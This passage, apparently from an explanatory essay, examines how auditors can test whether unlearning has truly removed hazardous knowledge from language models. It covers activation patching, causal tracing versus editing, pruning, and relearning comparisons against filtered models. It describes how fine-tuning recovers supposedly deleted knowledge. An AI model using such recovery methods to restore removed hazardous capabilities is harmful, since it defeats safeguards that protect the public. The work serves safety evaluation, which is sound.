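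Patching can still miss rare pathways because the auditor has to choose the prompts. The auditor also has to define what holding the mediator fixed means. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* stresses that a controlled direct effect is meaningful only if the analyst can describe a well-defined intervention on the mediator. An auditor can easily overwrite an activation with any number, but the rest of the network may never have received that number in training.

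### The choice of replacement

An intervention can replace a component's output with zero, its average output, or its output on another prompt, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a module outputs 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones, and later layers rely on a value near 10. Replacing the output with 10 removes only the information about truth. Replacing it with 0 also removes that information, but may disrupt the later layers so badly that the model fails at everything. The average isn't always safer. If the module outputs +3 or −3 equally often, its average is 0, which it never produces.

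Replacing a module's output with its output from another prompt at least uses a value the module can produce. That value may still form a new combination with the residual stream, which could represent a toxin while the module's output represents a bridge. Adding random noise to the prompt, another common way to create a reference run, can also produce unusual activations throughout the network.

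Unusual activations can mislead an auditor in either direction. They may lower the score by damaging the network, which makes the module look more important than it is and the remainder seem to hold less hazardous knowledge than it does, or they may activate a route that no real prompt would use. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change a model's behavior, may succeed through unintended pathways.

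A route to the hazardous knowledge that no prompt can activate may be harmless if the model's weights are private. If the weights are public, anyone can overwrite activations, so the route counts against the claim that the knowledge is isolated in one pathway. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several replacement activations and check that each one leaves harmless abilities intact.

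### Finding a fact and changing it

Patching can also suggest where a fact is stored, but this has proved a poor guide to where a developer should edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied causal tracing, the version of patching that researchers had used to choose which layers to edit. In one example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, is given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If most of it returns, the activations at those layers probably carry the fact.

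Hase and colleagues applied tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and each of several layers, they also used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

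ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict at most layers. But the result also held for harder tasks and other editing methods. One of the tasks was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the correct answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most on an artificial task where the edited model had to answer correctly despite noise in the prompt, which is almost the same setup as tracing.

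Hase and colleagues suggest that information accumulates over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They tested only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

A successful edit doesn't show that the knowledge was in the edited layers, so RMU's success wouldn't show that hazardous knowledge was in the three layers it changes. Similarly, a strong causal tracing effect in the designated module doesn't show that deleting the module would remove the knowledge.

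Developers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, even in newer methods such as AlphaEdit (2025). But in their survey, Barez and colleagues treat localization as a starting point for understanding a mechanism, because a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of that mechanism. Other researchers now skip tracing and search directly for components whose removal has the effect they want.

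### Components tied to a fact and a format

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, carried out such a search. They asked whether a model uses the same components for a fact when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, picks from several options or judges whether a statement is true. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask that selected attention heads and MLP neurons. The training had these goals:

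- Necessity: setting the selected components to zero should bring the model's answer down to chance.
- Sufficiency: when a placeholder replaces the subject of the question, such as "France", restoring only the selected components' original activations should bring back the correct answer.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
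- Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible.

The masks were tested on rephrased questions that weren't used to train them. On questions about countries' official languages, setting the selected components of OLMo-2-7B to zero lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% of its original value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the selected components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy that the placeholder had removed. Results were similar in the other models, although the drops ranged from 10% to 93% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

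This evidence is unusually strong for interventions on such small parts of a network. Barez and colleagues write that sets of components are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behavior. The evidence about where facts are stored is weaker, because the search was designed to find components that affect one format but not the others. The masks might include components that connect a format to a fact stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other components may contribute to a fact, and that they didn't count how many different sets could support it.

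The study also reports a behavioral result that doesn't depend on masks. If all formats drew on one store of facts, a model that learned a fact in one format should be able to use it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of testable cases during OLMo-3-7B's training, the fact didn't appear in the other format when expected. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

Reasoning step by step partly offset the effect of deleting components. In a test with Gemma-2-9B on the countries of famous landmarks, deleting the selected components by setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Deleting the components for a different format did more harm when the model reasoned. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by 11–31% with reasoning and by at most 8% without it, which suggests that reasoning uses several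 formats' components.

A developer who deletes a module and tests the model only on WMDP's multiple-choice questions could therefore miss knowledge that the model can still express in written answers or reach through reasoning. These experiments covered well-known facts, such as capitals and languages, but hazardous knowledge often involves procedures, which may be organized differently.

### Skills that no group of neurons contains

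In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether pruning neurons could remove one skill and keep another. They trained small networks to report whether certain sets of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each network learned six simple skills, each using three bits, and two composite skills, each combining three of the simple ones. They then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one composite skill, hoping to remove the other.

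Pruning often failed to remove the unwanted skill. Even when a network was pruned as far as possible without losing the wanted skill, a little further training could restore part of the unwanted one. The composite skills are hard to learn from scratch, so the quick recovery suggests that parts of the mechanism had survived the pruning. The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the skills were, and pruning did remove the unwanted skill in some networks.

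Michaud and colleagues had more success when they changed the network before pruning it. They continued training on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights toward zero together. Afterward, they couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This supports designing or training a network for isolation rather than looking for a hazardous module in a finished one, though a network that learns eight bit-counting tasks is much simpler than a language model.

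They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. Their importance scores didn't detect a clear division between Python and non-Python neurons. They didn't measure how much of the model's other knowledge survived.

Removing components can even improve a capability. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for groups of up to three attention heads whose removal would raise a model's score. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, coding and two language tasks. For each model and task, they picked the best group on one set of questions and tested it on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, while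 Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. Many of the gains were small, and some, such as a rise from 50.4% to 52.0% on a coding test, could easily be due to chance.

To show how training could produce this, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed a simplified attention model that learns two tasks, one of which requires a certain input feature while the other requires ignoring it. They proved that training can concentrate the conflict in particular heads, so that removing them improves one task and harms the other, even though the full model is the best possible compromise. They don't claim that this explains the gains in the real models.

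The models studied had not gone through unlearning, but the result is still a reason to test the removal claim under more than one deletion. Removing a few more heads might bring answers back, as deleting S did in the earlier example of canceling routes.

### Activations that look the same but relearn at different speeds

Interventions on activations don't change the parameters, so they can't establish the durability claim. That claim depends on how quickly further training would change the parameters, which we can't necessarily infer from the current activations.

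A network with two weights is enough to show this. The input $x$ has an average square of 1, the hidden activation is $h = ax$, and the output is $y = bh$. If $a = 0$, $h$ and $y$ are zero on every input, whatever $b$ is, so any statistic calculated from the activations is the same for $b = 1$ as for $b = 0.01$.

Now suppose somebody trains the network to output $y = x$, using gradient descent with small steps on half the squared error. The strength of the connection from input to output is $ab$, and it grows at the rate

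$$\frac{d(ab)}{dt} = (1-ab)(a^2+b^2).$$

With $a = 0$, the starting rate is $b^2$, which is 1 for $b = 1$ and 0.0001 for $b = 0.01$. The network with $b = 0.01$ speeds up as its weights grow, but it still takes about nine times as long to learn half the connection. If $b = 0$, the weights never change, because both gradients are zero.

The network with $b = 1$ resembles an unlearned model in which the developer has blocked a capability early in the network but left the later computation intact. Patching could distinguish it from the network with $b = 0.01$, because setting $h$ to $x$ produces the right output when $b = 1$ and almost no output when $b = 0.01$. But the auditor would have to know which activation to restore. In a real model, fine-tuning searches for such a change automatically.

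A capability can also move within the network during training. Barez and colleagues describe cases where a model keeps using the same algorithm but different components come to implement it. A patching result from before fine-tuning may therefore not apply afterward.

### Separating relearning from learning

If an audited model answers virology questions after fine-tuning on virology texts, it might have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the texts. Comparing it with a model trained on filtered data that never included the hazardous material helps to separate the two. Suppose both models score 25% before fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning, the audited model scores 60% and the filtered model 35%. The texts and practice with the test format can account for the filtered model's 10-point gain. The audited model's additional 25 points probably come from something that the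 deletion left behind.

The comparison is fair only if the models otherwise have similar abilities, because prior skills can greatly affect learning. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a composite bit-counting skill together with its four simpler parts, 27 out of 40 learned the composite skill. When they trained networks on the composite skill alone, none of 40 learned it, even after 2 billion examples. If a developer filtered all of biology out of the comparison model's training data, that model could learn virology much more slowly than one that knows ordinary biology but no virology. The audited model would then seem to have kept hazardous knowledge even if it had kept only ordinary biology. The filter should remove the same material that the module was supposed to hold, and as little else as possible.

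O'Brien and colleagues built such comparison models at a realistic scale. They trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using different versions of a filter for text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of such text. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a model that never learned something may still get it from an outside source, such as a search tool. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so the claim that filtering is durable applies only to knowledge stored in the parameters.

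A resistant model may still be able to learn the subject. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% as much text as the models had originally trained on, and a longer attack might succeed. The durability claim therefore compares an audited model with a filtered one and doesn't require the audited model to resist every attack.

Training a filtered model is expensive, but the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) doesn't require one. Deeb and Roger divided the facts that a model should have forgotten into two groups, fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. They chose facts that wouldn't help anyone guess the rest, just as knowing some strangers' birthdays doesn't help you guess another's. If the model's answers on the untrained facts improve, it must have kept information about them.

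Fine-tuning on the available facts recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on knowledge learned in pretraining. Restoring some facts evidently restored access to many others, which suggests that unlearning had mostly blocked access to the knowledge rather than erased each fact. Unlearning appeared more robust when the models had learned the facts in a later fine-tuning stage. Tests such as TOFU, which use facts taught by fine-tuning, may therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

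Facts that don't help to predict one another are harder to find in hazardous biology, because someone who learns how one virus enters a cell can make a better guess about a related virus. A filtered model would show how much of the improvement comes from such guesses. Another option is to fine-tune on unrelated text, which restored much of the hazardous biology score that Jin and colleagues had removed from their models.

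A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Barez and colleagues cite research in which the return of suppressed behavior after fine-tuning depended on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. An auditor who tried only one combination might conclude that the knowledge was gone when another would have recovered it. The filtered model needs the same range of attempts, and the fairest comparison is between the fastest recovery found for each model.
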